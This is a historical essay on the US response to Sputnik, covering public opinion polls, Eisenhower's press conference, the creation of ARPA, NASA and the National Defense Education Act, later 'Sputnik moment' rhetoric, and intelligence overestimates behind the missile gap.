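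The satellite was also more vivid. RussianSpaceWeb attributes much of its effect to people being able to see it cross the sky and pick up its signal on a simple radio, although most of them were probably looking at the rocket's spent core stage. But only about 4 per cent of Americans had seen either of the first two Sputniks two months after the launch, according to the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), a summary of two days of talks by social psychologists. For nearly everyone else, press and broadcast coverage made the satellite vivid. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* recounts that NBC interrupted its programmes on the first evening to play the signal, and that *Newsweek* scrapped more than a million printed covers about new cars to make room for the satellite.

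The alarm took time to build, which fits a cascade better than a simple shock. On the first night, the switchboard at New York's police headquarters, which officials treated as a gauge of public anxiety, got no calls about the satellite. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3* quotes a *Newsweek* correspondent in Boston who found "massive indifference" the next day, and another in Denver who reported that people were talking more about football and flu than about the satellite. The furor came within the week, as journalists and politicians worked out what the satellite might mean for national security.

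Some politicians reacted immediately. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri demanded an investigation and called the launch "but more proof" of Soviet missile superiority, so he must already have thought the case strong. According to an aide, Senator Lyndon Johnson began planning an inquiry by his own subcommittee that same night. NASA notes that he saw an issue that could help his career and his party as well as the country. Congress was not in session, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Made-in-U.S.S.R. 'Moon' Circles Earth; Space Era Advent Jolts Washington* remarked that there would have been questions if its members had been in town. Birkland's account would lead us to expect these reactions, but it doesn't explain why the August announcement didn't produce them. The account also risks circularity, because it is easy to decide afterwards that the event that drew attention was the focusing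 event.

Comparing two events cannot show which explanation matters most, particularly when they differed in so many ways. Sputnik was the first satellite, and the United States had nothing similar to show. It was also followed by two related events. The Soviets launched a larger satellite with a dog on board on 3 November, and on 6 December an American Vanguard rocket rose four feet and exploded in front of television cameras. Much of what people remember as the reaction to Sputnik is a reaction to all three events.

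### Was there a mass panic?

The polls show much less alarm than the headlines do. The best evidence on what people knew comes from two University of Michigan surveys, taken about six months before and after the launch. The figures below come from the International Affairs Seminars summary, except for the Michigan surveys and the last row. The summary doesn't give sample sizes or exact dates for the commercial polls.

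| Survey | Who and when | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 1,919 adults, 1957, before the launch | 54% had no knowledge of earth satellites |
| University of Michigan | 1,547 adults, spring 1958 | Those with no knowledge had fallen below 10% within a month of the launch |
| Sidney Hollander Associates | Baltimore, 1957 | 60% had heard of satellites, but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what they were |
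| Gallup | Washington and Chicago, after the launch | 50% thought Sputnik a blow to American prestige |
| Opinion Research Corporation | After the launch | 13% thought the US dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, 46% at least level |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* | Minnesota, after the launch | 65% thought the US could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Gallup | Soon after the launch | About half thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets |

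The Michigan figures show how quickly the news travelled. *News Media Study, 1957* (Withey and Davis, 1984) describes the first survey, which asked adults in personal interviews about the news media, science and earth satellites. The researchers repeated about a quarter of it in 1958. The University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Survey of Consumer Attitudes and Behavior, Spring 1958* (1992) asked people to compare Russian and American science and tested what they knew about satellites. Its interviewers preferred to speak to the head of the family, usually the husband, and men tended to know more about satellites than women. This preference may exaggerate the increase a little, but it could not produce a change of this size.

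Despite all the articles about satellites, the share of people in Baltimore with a realistic idea of what one was hardly changed after the launch. When asked how the Russians had done it, 54 per cent of people there did not know and 25 per cent said that the Russians tried harder. These results fit poorly with the idea that people reacted because they had learned so much. People who knew the least at the start were often the least concerned, and Gallup found that only about half of its respondents were surprised, including many who had known nothing about satellites before the launch.

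The Opinion Research Corporation figures give the best picture of the public mood. The first two groups together, 49 per cent of respondents, thought the United States was behind, which is close to Gallup's figure for missiles. But nearly three-quarters of them expected the country to catch up. Most Minnesotans thought 30 days would be enough to launch a satellite, when Wernher von Braun was asking for 60.

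Interviews with voters suggest some unease beneath this confidence. The political analyst Samuel Lubell found no panic or hysteria, but he sensed misgivings in New Jersey behind a show of unconcern, and a feeling that the country must do something to catch up. But a reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, mostly got a grin and a joke. By early 1958, according to American Heritage, more than a third of Americans thought the Soviets could destroy most American cities within hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s. Without answers to the same questions from before the launch, nobody can tell how much Sputnik contributed to these fears.

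The psychologists at the 1958 seminar concluded that any trauma had occurred "in Washington and not among the general public". The historian Yanek Mieczkowski has since reached a similar view. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* summarises his argument that politicians and journalists created the crisis, some out of sincere fear and others because they saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable. Defence companies and scientists joined in, hoping for contracts and research grants. The polls do not support the claim in NASA's Vanguard history that the furor was "all but universal" by the end of the first week for the country as a whole, though it may well be true of the newspapers and Congress.

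Officials nevertheless believed that the public was alarmed. According to the seminar summary, they judged its mood by the amount of news coverage and by what commentators were saying, and acted on that judgement. Mail could have misled Congress in a similar way during an earlier dispute over tariffs, when 90 per cent of it favoured protection while polls showed majorities for extending the existing trade law. The ten legislators could make the same kind of mistake. They will all act if each expects at least six others to, and a newspaper can create that expectation whether or not it reports the country's mood accurately.

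### The press conference of 9 October

Eisenhower tried to calm the country on 9 October, when he took questions from 245 reporters for about half an hour. The day before, he had told Detlev Bronk that he hoped to "allay hysteria and alarm" without belittling the Soviet achievement. Many of his points followed *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (Dulles, 1957), in which his secretary of state had written that the launch involved "no basic discovery" and that the Soviets had benefited from German rocket work at Peenemünde.

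In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1957), the first reporter asked what the United States was going to do about the Soviet satellite and missile. Eisenhower replied with a history of the American satellite project and its rise in cost from $22 million to $110 million. He also said that the Russians had captured "all of the German scientists" at Peenemünde, but the most famous of them, von Braun, was building rockets for the US Army in Alabama.

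Eisenhower's best-known remark about Sputnik was that it did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". In the same answer he said it proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, "and that is important". Both statements were reasonable and matched what his intelligence agencies believed, but together they sounded equivocal. He also said he wished the United States were further ahead with missiles and that the satellite's weight had astonished American scientists. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* suggests he would have been more convincing if he had said first that he was unconcerned and kept to that message.

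A more disciplined performance might have helped, but Eisenhower would still have had little to show the reporters. When one asked him to assess the Soviet missile claim, he refused, saying only that the Soviets had fired objects a long way and that nobody could judge a missile's military value without knowing its accuracy. The argument was good and anyone could check it, but it reassured people only about what the Soviets had not yet proved.

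Eisenhower's more reassuring evidence was secret. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and American Heritage reports that the pictures showed no preparations for a first strike. On 12 September Allen Dulles had also told the National Security Council that the intelligence agencies were seeing fewer heavy bombers on Soviet airfields than they had expected, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Publishing any photographs would have meant admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace. Eisenhower feared that the admission would damage his dealings with Khrushchev over Berlin and nuclear testing, and that proof of American superiority would lead the Soviets to spend more on arms. The Soviets already knew about the flights but could not yet shoot the planes down, so the secrecy mainly kept Americans from learning what the flights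 had found.

American Heritage goes too far in saying that Eisenhower knew the Soviets were well behind in missiles. At the same September meeting, Dulles said that coverage of the Tyuratam test site was "not yet adequate". The photographs gave Eisenhower reason to stay calm, but publishing them would not have settled how many missiles the Soviets might soon build.

Eisenhower's listeners had not seen the evidence and had only his word. A president who had seen reassuring photographs would tell the country not to worry, but so might one who had neglected its defences and wanted to avoid blame. His statement was therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Trust in him as a general could partly make up for this, and one reporter mentioned the "great faith" that Americans had in his military knowledge. But a senator who trusted him could not be sure that other senators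 did, and still had to decide whether to be the one defending the president if the Soviets launched something else.

People were arguing about national priorities and official secrecy as well as facts. The *New York Post* agreed with Eisenhower that Sputnik could not hurt anyone, but still complained of poor planning, faulty education and a nation better at making washing machines than satellites. More information might not have satisfied its editors. On 21 October *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. This supported the administration's claim to be well informed, but the magazine's editor was furious that it had told the public so little of what it knew.

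The secrecy also kept some of Eisenhower's advisers from sharing his confidence. In November a panel of defence experts under H. Rowan Gaither warned the National Security Council that by late 1959 the country might be "critically vulnerable" to Soviet missiles. According to American Heritage, the panel did not know about the U-2 evidence.

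## How waiting proposals became American policy

By November 1957 most people in Washington agreed that the government should respond to Sputnik but disagreed about how. Much of what the government did over the next year drew on ideas that scientists, officials and legislators had been promoting for some time.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of how waiting proposals become policy. He noticed the pattern while working on federal health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems that people want the government to solve, proposals that specialists are developing, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A stalled proposal can pass when all three meet, during a short period he called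 a policy window.

Advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, help to bring the streams together, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains. They may push a proposal for years while looking for a problem to attach it to. A crisis can supply the problem, but Kingdon thought a crisis was rarely enough by itself, as Wolfensberger notes in *From Sputnik to the Moon* (2007). American interest in energy policy jumped after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, faded while President Carter was seeking support for his energy programme, and returned with the petrol queues of 1979.

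The theory fits almost anything. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, considers this both the reason the theory is popular and its weakness. Once a law has passed, anyone can find a problem, a proposal and a mood that seem to explain it. A stricter test is to ask what people had already proposed by 3 October 1957, the day before the launch, and what changed afterwards.

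### The science adviser and ARPA

Appointing a science adviser was one of the quickest measures because Eisenhower could do it without asking Congress. The government already had a Science Advisory Committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization, and before anyone knew about Sputnik, its members had arranged to meet Eisenhower. When they met on 15 October, he said he couldn't understand why Americans were so worked up about the satellite, but he also suggested that "perhaps this alarm could be turned to a collective result". In Kingdon's terms, the president was acting as a policy entrepreneur, using a public mood he thought mistaken.

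Isidor Rabi, a physicist on the committee, proposed a presidential science adviser. On 7 November Eisenhower named James Killian to the job. Killian was the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had led a secret study of surprise attack in 1955. Eisenhower also moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. According to the Eisenhower Library, he was responding to a loss of public confidence and to competition among the armed services for prestigious missile programmes. The launch mainly increased the scientists' access to policymakers. Killian attended meetings of the cabinet and the National Security Council, and became one of the president's most trusted advisers.

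The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, grew out of an older complaint rather than a finished plan. Scientists had warned through the 1950s that the Defense Department organised its research badly. The Army, Navy and Air Force had each set up an office to build missiles quickly. Neil McElroy, who became secretary of defense five days after the launch, wanted a single agency to stop the services competing over space and missile defence. By late 1957, Time reported, he was promising to appoint one manager for both fields within a month.

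The services fought the plan, but ARPA started work in early 1958 with $520 million and control of all American space programmes. Congress had already provided some of this money for other offices. Van Atta (2008) writes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that NASA took over the agency's space role within the first year. ARPA's budget later fell as low as $186 million, and the agency survived on research into missile defence, new materials and the detection of nuclear tests.

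### Budgets that were already rising

After Sputnik, the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research and science education, roughly tripled between fiscal years 1958 and 1959. Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation* gives its appropriation as $40 million for 1958 and $134 million for 1959, and popular accounts use similar figures. The NSF's *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1958* records $49.75 million, and its *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1959* records $136 million. The agency's higher 1958 total may include money that Congress added after the launch, since that fiscal year ran from July 1957 to June 1958.

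The accounts also show where the extra money went. The figures below are the sums the agency committed each year, in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Fiscal 1958 | Fiscal 1959 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 19.4 | 46.0 | 2.4 |
| Research facilities | 6.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Graduate fellowships | 5.6 | 13.1 | 2.3 |
| Institutes for teachers | 12.2 | 33.2 | 2.7 |
| New course content | 0.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
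| Special projects in science education | 0.6 | 8.9 | 14.4 |

Small education programmes grew fastest, while the largest sums went to research and teacher training, which the agency already supported. Reports about Soviet schools had worried Congress for several years. By the summer of 1957, all but five states had a science or mathematics institute that teachers could attend.

The NSF's budget had also more than doubled, after inflation, in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch. That June, the agency had recommended cautious federal help for university laboratories. Mazuzan concludes that Sputnik "merely" sped the government along a course the NSF had already recommended. He was the agency's historian, and an agency has some interest in appearing to have been right early, but the earlier budget increases support his conclusion.

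Missile spending had grown faster still. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts it at $3 million in 1953 and $1.4 billion in 1957. The Air Force was already developing the Atlas and Titan ICBMs and the shorter-range Thor, the Army had Jupiter, and the Navy was working on the submarine-launched Polaris.

Eisenhower was more willing to raise these programmes' priority than their funding. On 18 October 1957 Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the cabinet that the American satellite programme would stay on schedule, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Administration Reviews the U.S. Satellite Program Following the Soviet Launch*. By 22 January 1958 the president had given satellites, missile defence and all five missiles "the highest priority above all others". But the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* (1958) also records that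 he insisted on approving the size of missile orders himself. Because so many programmes shared the top priority, it did little to settle which should get money first.

He had technical reasons to wait. The first ICBMs used liquid fuel, which crews had to load shortly before launch, and he expected solid-fuel missiles to make the liquid-fuel ones obsolete. According to National Security Council minutes, he questioned how much money for missiles the government could justify requesting during a discussion of the 1959 military budget. He still thought the manned bomber was a better weapon and expected missiles to matter more for their psychological effect.

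The first increases were small. One plan to speed up military programmes required authority to commit another $411 million in fiscal 1958, but it would have added only $91 million, or less than a quarter of one per cent, to that year's planned spending of $38.67 billion.

The defence budget rose by about $2 billion, roughly 5 per cent of that planned spending. *Eisenhower for Our Time* attributes the increase to Sputnik, the Gaither panel's report and Democratic claims of a missile gap, without separating their effects. It suggests that Eisenhower could consider this a victory, because the panel had wanted $3 billion to $5 billion more each year. But he did not think the country needed even the extra $2 billion.

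### Johnson's hearings and NASA

Lyndon Johnson opened his subcommittee's hearings on 25 November 1957 and continued them into January. Senator Symington had wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate instead. Both men were possible candidates for president in 1960. Symington wanted to blame Eisenhower, while some Republicans wanted to blame Eisenhower's Democratic predecessor, Harry Truman. Johnson could make all of them look petty by taking a more bipartisan line.

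Events during the hearings helped Johnson. On 5 December John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained that the mere postponement of a Vanguard launch had made the country "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World", according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). The rocket exploded the next day. On 23 January Johnson presented 17 recommendations. His subcommittee had found that the Soviet Union led in space and missile development and, if nothing changed, would soon overtake the United States in manned air power.

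In a Gallup poll that March, 40 per cent of Americans named the economy as the country's most important problem and only 7 per cent named Sputnik or space. But Congress remained interested, and by early February its members had suggested several ways to run a space programme. Senators Albert Gore and Clinton Anderson wanted to give it to the Atomic Energy Commission, while Hubert Humphrey and Estes Kefauver proposed a new department of science and technology.

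Eisenhower didn't want a civilian space agency at first. On 4 February he told Republican leaders in Congress that the only practical use for satellites in the foreseeable future was reconnaissance. "That's military, that's the big thing," he said, arguing that the Defense Department should keep the whole programme. Killian and Vice President Richard Nixon argued that a civilian programme would be better for science and world opinion. Eisenhower reluctantly let Killian draw up a plan.

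On 5 March Killian proposed turning an existing federal research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, into NASA. The committee, founded in 1915, had about 8,000 employees and an annual budget of around $100 million. Killian's staff and the Bureau of the Budget wrote the bill so quickly that Johnson said it had "whizzed through the Pentagon on a motorcycle".

The bill reached Congress on 2 April. Six weeks later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik III, which weighed about one and a half tons, and the House passed its version on 2 June after only two hours of debate. The Senate wanted a powerful policy board to oversee military and civilian projects, which Eisenhower feared would come between him and NASA's director. Over a private dinner on 7 July, he and Johnson agreed to create a council with the president as its chair. Congress approved the final bill on 16 July and Eisenhower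 signed it on 29 July, less than ten months after the first Sputnik. By contrast, politicians had argued for five years before creating the NSF, even though they agreed after the Second World War that the government should support science.

### The education act

Federal aid to schools had been stuck longer than any of the other proposals. The Senate passed several bills in the late 1940s and the 1950s, but all of them died in the House. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, blamed the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbied against most federal education money. He said its three Rs were "Reds, race, and religion". Opponents warned of socialism and of money going to Catholic schools. Bills also lost the votes they needed when someone added an amendment against racial discrimination.

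Shortly after the launch, McClure wrote a memo telling his chairman, Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, that Sputnik was their opportunity. He recalled that Hill summoned the staff within ten minutes of reaching his office. The staff asked scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what the country needed, and had a list by mid-December and a bill by January. They worked with Carl Elliott, also from Alabama, who chaired the House education subcommittee. McClure named the bill the National Defense Education Act. He thought the title "God-awful", but knew that few members would want to vote against defence.

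Accounts differ on how much of the act already existed. According to the Senate Historical Office's *Stewart E. McClure* and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, McClure suggested a new label for a bill that Congress was already considering. In McClure's own account, the staff collected proposals from many people and drafted the bill after the launch. Supporters had been waiting to pass federal aid, but the earlier bills had concentrated on school buildings and teachers' pay. The new act focused on science, mathematics, foreign languages and help for students, which were easier to present as a reply to the Soviet Union.

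The administration had moved in the same direction before October. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that he and Eisenhower had given up on a bill for classrooms because it could not pass. Eisenhower had then suggested doing something for mathematics and science teaching. He sent the resulting plan to Congress on 27 January 1958. The Conversation's *Do sputnik moments spur educational reform* says he took up the cause after reading articles in *Life* magazine that spring, but Congress already had his proposal by then.

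Lawrence Derthick, the commissioner of education, urged Congress to pass the act but conceded that "as of this moment, we are not in grave danger", according to FEE, an American free-market advocacy group. A Senate committee reported hearing that the United States was probably ahead in many scientific fields. The act's supporters could still argue, as Derthick did, that the danger lay 10 or 15 years away, so legislators did not need to believe in a general Soviet lead to vote for it.

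Other people used the bill for their own purposes. A Republican staff member infuriated universities by getting a loyalty oath added at the last minute. He hoped this would help him keep his job under Senator Barry Goldwater, but Goldwater fired him. Elliott probably cared most about scholarships. A former aide told WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott had gone to Congress to create them. The House denounced them as wasteful and socialist, so the act offered loans instead. McClure called this a clever tactic, because members who had defeated the scholarships paid little attention to the rest of the bill.

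The act became law on 2 September 1958. The Hechinger Report's figure of $887 million is the amount Congress authorised over four years, and the money arrived gradually. In the first year, according to the National Science Foundation, 1,201 colleges and universities received $30.5 million for student loans, or about $25,000 each. The act also paid for 1,000 graduate fellowships and 19 centres for the study of foreign languages and regions.

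### What would have happened anyway

Historians disagree about how much of this depended on Sputnik. Like Mazuzan, Wayne Urban stresses what came before it. His *More Than Science and Sputnik* (2010) traces the education act to people who had wanted federal aid for years. Barbara Barksdale Clowse, in *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981), gives more weight to the crisis, which helped supporters get past the objections that had defeated earlier bills. Wolfensberger has no doubt that the United States would have acted differently if an ally such as Britain had launched the first satellite.

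The launch probably mattered more for some measures than for others. The budgets of the NSF and the missile programmes were already growing and would very likely have kept growing without it, though the NSF's would hardly have tripled in a year. Appointing a science adviser was a small step from the committee Eisenhower already had. NASA depended more on the launch, since Eisenhower accepted a civilian agency only when Congress was pressing him with rival bills.

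The education act is the hardest to judge. The administration would presumably have proposed its mathematics and science plan in 1958 without a satellite, but the House had repeatedly blocked federal aid and might have done so again. Opposition to such aid outlasted the act, despite McClure's claim that the act ended it. President John F. Kennedy, who took office in 1961, could not get his own education bill through Congress even with the 1958 act as a precedent, which suggests that Sputnik had overcome a real obstacle. But in 1965, with Johnson as president and pushing hard for it, Congress passed a much larger school aid law without any comparable shock. So Sputnik may only have brought federal aid forward by several years.

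McClure was proud of the memo but doubted that his part was essential, saying someone else had probably had the same idea a week later. Many people were looking for a chance to pass federal aid, so any one advocate was easier to replace than the launch.

Later events also contributed to the rise in spending after Sputnik. Research and development spending by the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA rose from under $5 billion in 1959 to more than $13 billion in 1964. If it had followed the trend of 1955 to 1959, it would have reached only about $6 billion. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing the next month. The historian Michael Beschloss, whom Wolfensberger quotes, thinks Kennedy might never have done so without those two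 events. Space spending rose by half in 1961, and the following year's space budget exceeded all those before 1961 combined.

### The label without the laws

Politicians have kept trying to repeat the success of 1958. In 2007 members of both parties mentioned Sputnik as they passed the America COMPETES Act, which called for billions of dollars for mathematics and science education (Education Week, 2007). They had no new satellite to point to, but many of the measures were ready because a National Academies report had recommended them in 2005. The act also created ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA. Congress gave the agency no substantial money until 2009, when it provided $400 million as part of the response to a recession.

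In a speech on 29 November 2010, Energy Secretary Steven Chu called the energy race with China a possible Sputnik moment. He had proposals, including more money for research, but Republicans who had promised to cut spending had won control of the House four weeks earlier. The administration had requested about $300 million for ARPA-E for 2011, and Congress provided about $180 million.

Obama used the phrase more confidently in his State of the Union address on 25 January 2011. "This is our generation's Sputnik moment," he said, and called for more research in medicine, information technology and clean energy. He wanted 80 per cent of the country's electricity to come from clean sources by 2035 and a million electric vehicles on the road by 2015. In the same speech he proposed freezing much domestic spending for five years, which made a large new programme less likely. Congress never adopted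 the electricity target, and that August it passed a law capping discretionary spending for a decade. Americans had bought only about 400,000 plug-in vehicles by the end of 2015.

In the summer of 2021 China tested a weapon that could glide and manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, sending it most of the way round the world. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in October that he did not know if this was quite a Sputnik moment, but that it was "very close to that". The test gave the public no radio signal to pick up, as Sputnik had, and most people learned of it from the *Financial Times*. The newspaper's sources said the weapon had missed its target by about two dozen miles. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

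American spending on such weapons was already increasing before the Chinese test and continued to increase after it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon requested $2.6 billion for hypersonic research for 2020, $3.2 billion for 2021 and $3.8 billion for 2022, all before the test, and $4.7 billion for 2023, after it. The request grew only slightly faster after the test, by 24 per cent, compared with 23 and 19 per cent in the previous two years. The government created no new agency like NASA, and Congress passed nothing comparable to the education act.

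People who know only the 1958 case will expect too much of such events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commentators call 20 events Sputnik moments, and that each raises the chance of a major new law within a year from 10 to 25 per cent. About five of the 20 will be followed by a law, and two of those laws would have passed anyway. A historian who studies only those five events will find a law after every shock, although the shocks made a difference in just three of the 20 cases.

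The phrase encourages this mistake because it comes from a case with an unusually large response. If Congress had ignored the satellite, politicians would hardly invoke it to win votes for science budgets. The cases of Chu, Obama and Milley can't show the true success rate either, because anyone looking for failures would choose them. To estimate that rate, someone would have to list events as people applied the label, before the results were known, and then follow each alongside similar proposals that had no shock to help them. DeepSeek's R1, which also led to a weaker American response than Sputnik did, would belong on the list.

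## The missile gap: how the shock distorted later estimates

For almost four years after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs by the early 1960s. Politicians compared this forecast with the smaller force the United States was planning and warned of a missile gap. By 1961 the United States was ahead, with about forty operational missiles to the Soviet Union's four or so.

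### The estimates year by year

The Gaither panel raised the first official alarm. It presented its report on 7 November 1957, four days after the second Sputnik launch, and urged the government to raise its planned ICBM force from 80 to 600. A month later the intelligence agencies issued the special estimate that the Soviet force could grow from ten ICBMs to 500.

In August 1958 the analysts moved the dates back a little. They now estimated, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, that the Soviet Union could have ten ICBMs in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In a footnote, they warned again that they had picked these numbers arbitrarily to measure Soviet capacity. But they also wrote that Soviet planners wanted a sizeable force "at the earliest practicable date", so readers could take the numbers as a forecast, even though the analysts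 admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy such a force.

The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) contains the agencies' first estimate of how many launchers the Soviets would probably have. By August, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies could no longer agree on a single range. They described three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency said which it found most likely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the numbers these choices implied for mid-1961.

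| Estimate | Main figure, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Army and Navy, mid-1961 | Main figure / Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | – | – | – |
| August 1958 | 100 to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | towards 140 | 350 to 450 / 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 / 700 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 150 to 300 / 550 |
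| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 50 | – | 75 to 125 / 250 |
| Later finding | 4 | | | |

The 1957 and 1958 figures count missiles the agencies thought the Soviet Union could have. The figures from 1960 on count missiles on launchers, or launchers ready for use, that the agencies thought it probably had. The main figure for August 1960 is the CIA director's. The last row comes from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), in which the agencies concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site. The Soviets could also have fired a few of these missiles from the test range at Tyuratam.

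The February 1960 forecast, for a date only 16 months away, was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. Even the September 1961 figure, an estimate for that month, was at least twice the true number.

### A better estimate before Sputnik than after it

In December 1957 the agencies moved their estimate of when the first Soviet ICBMs would be operational from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By June 1961 most of the agencies had concluded that the first missiles became operational around 1 January 1960, and the Army and Navy thought even that was too early. The estimate from before Sputnik had therefore been about right, and the revised one was at least six months too early.

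The same December estimate contained what the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls the "greatest overestimate" of the period. Howard Stoertz, who wrote this internal review in 1968, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the estimates' errors, because in 1956 he had joined the staff that prepared them. He does defend his colleagues by arguing that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but did not cause it.

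Analysts' beliefs about Soviet engineering had become more accurate during 1957, but the analysts wrongly assumed that a country with a working rocket would soon have a large rocket force.

The rocket itself gave some reason to doubt this, because the size and power that let the R-7 orbit such heavy satellites also made it an awkward weapon. According to the CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, the missile weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas. Crews could probably move it long distances only by rail. They could not store its liquid propellants in the missile, so they had to keep at least five large rail tank cars' worth at the launch site for each one.

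Analysts noticed this problem in 1958 but drew a different conclusion. Some evidence suggested that the missile could carry a 5,000-pound warhead, which would require a very large rocket. Since such a rocket would be hard to deploy, they judged that the Soviets had probably designed the missile for a 2,000-pound warhead. By the spring of 1960 they had raised the figure to 6,000 pounds, but they still expected hundreds of missiles.

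### Estimating what nobody could see

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimates, explained the difficulty in a briefing note he dictated in February 1961. American radar and other equipment picked up nearly every successful Soviet test, so he felt fairly confident about how the missile performed. But he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal", and said he would have preferred to give no numbers at all. He felt obliged to give them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not counter.

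The agencies filled gaps in their evidence partly by reasoning about factories. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* describes what they called an exhaustive re-examination of the evidence in the spring of 1960, which did not positively identify a single operational ICBM unit or launch site outside the test range. They still believed that series production had begun, because of the time since the first test flights, the success of those flights and their increased frequency since early 1959, which made it easier to believe Khrushchev's claim that factories were turning out ICBMs. The test record was also compatible with a country that was testing a missile carefully and building very few.

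A year later the analysts worked through the example of a single large factory, though they had not identified one. It could make 10 to 15 ICBMs a month after an 18-month build-up, so it might have finished 200 to 300 by mid-1961. Subtracting those used for tests and space launches left 125 to 200 for the armed forces.

The analysts also calculated how many missiles Soviet planners ought to want. By their figures, about 50 launchers would be enough to threaten the 25 largest American metropolitan areas. About 100 could severely damage the bomber bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's long-range bombers, and 300 to 500 could also hit missile sites, command centres and other targets that were not heavily protected. They acknowledged that they had to use American standards for how much damage was enough and how certain an attacker would want to be of causing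 it.

In February 1960 the agencies called their judgement of Soviet goals the critical feature of the estimate, and said the judgement rested partly on such calculations. They thought 1961 would be the Soviet Union's best chance to gain an advantage, because the United States would soon protect its missiles in hardened sites. A quick build-up would have been the most dangerous Soviet move, and the analysts saw its value to the Soviets as a reason to expect it.

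### What an unsuccessful search can show

The agencies disagreed most sharply about how much they could learn from failing to find any missile bases. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief complained that much of the direct evidence pointed to a small programme, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart replied in the June 1961 estimate that the agencies had only partial coverage and could not expect to identify more than a small part of the programme. He also thought Soviet secrecy showed how important the missiles were to the Soviet Union.

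Who was right depended on how likely a search was to find an existing base. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Soviet Union has either ten bases or one, and that the Americans have the same chance of finding each base, independently of the others.

- If the chance is 5 per cent, they will miss all ten bases about 60 per cent of the time, and a single base 95 per cent of the time. Finding nothing is then only 1.6 times as likely with one base as with ten, so it says little.
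- If the chance is 30 per cent, they will miss all ten only about 3 per cent of the time, but a single base 70 per cent of the time. Finding nothing is now about 25 times as likely with one base as with ten.

The Army and Navy argued for a number closer to the higher figure. Building launchers for such a heavy missile was a major undertaking that depended on railways, and both services thought American intelligence would have noticed a substantial programme. The CIA was less sure. By June 1961 its analysts had looked at about 100 suspected areas and ruled out most of them, but they knew that large parts of the country remained uncovered and that they often learned the scale of a Soviet construction programme a year or two after it started.

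Soviet secrecy made it believable that missiles would be hard to detect. The authorities moved missile equipment at night, rerouted Western travellers, and gave missile troops false postal addresses for personal telegrams. But secrecy is poor evidence of a large force, because a country with very few missiles has just as much reason to hide them. Under the Air Force's argument, almost any search result was consistent with a big programme. The Air Force's intelligence chief wrote that if some of the suspected sites turned out to be mistakes, others would "undoubtedly" replace them.

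### Boasts, budgets and an election

Khrushchev wanted the Americans to believe in his missiles, so he announced series production in January 1959 and later said that missiles were coming off the line like sausages. In a footnote to the June 1961 estimate, analysts cited a clandestine source who had previously been reliable on military matters. According to the source, Soviet missile officers had said that their government magnified each success to support a pretence of having "hundreds" of ICBMs, which one or more of them called "idle talk". The officers still expected the force to reach that size eventually, so the report did not settle the matter, but it described the situation in 1961 more accurately than the main text did.

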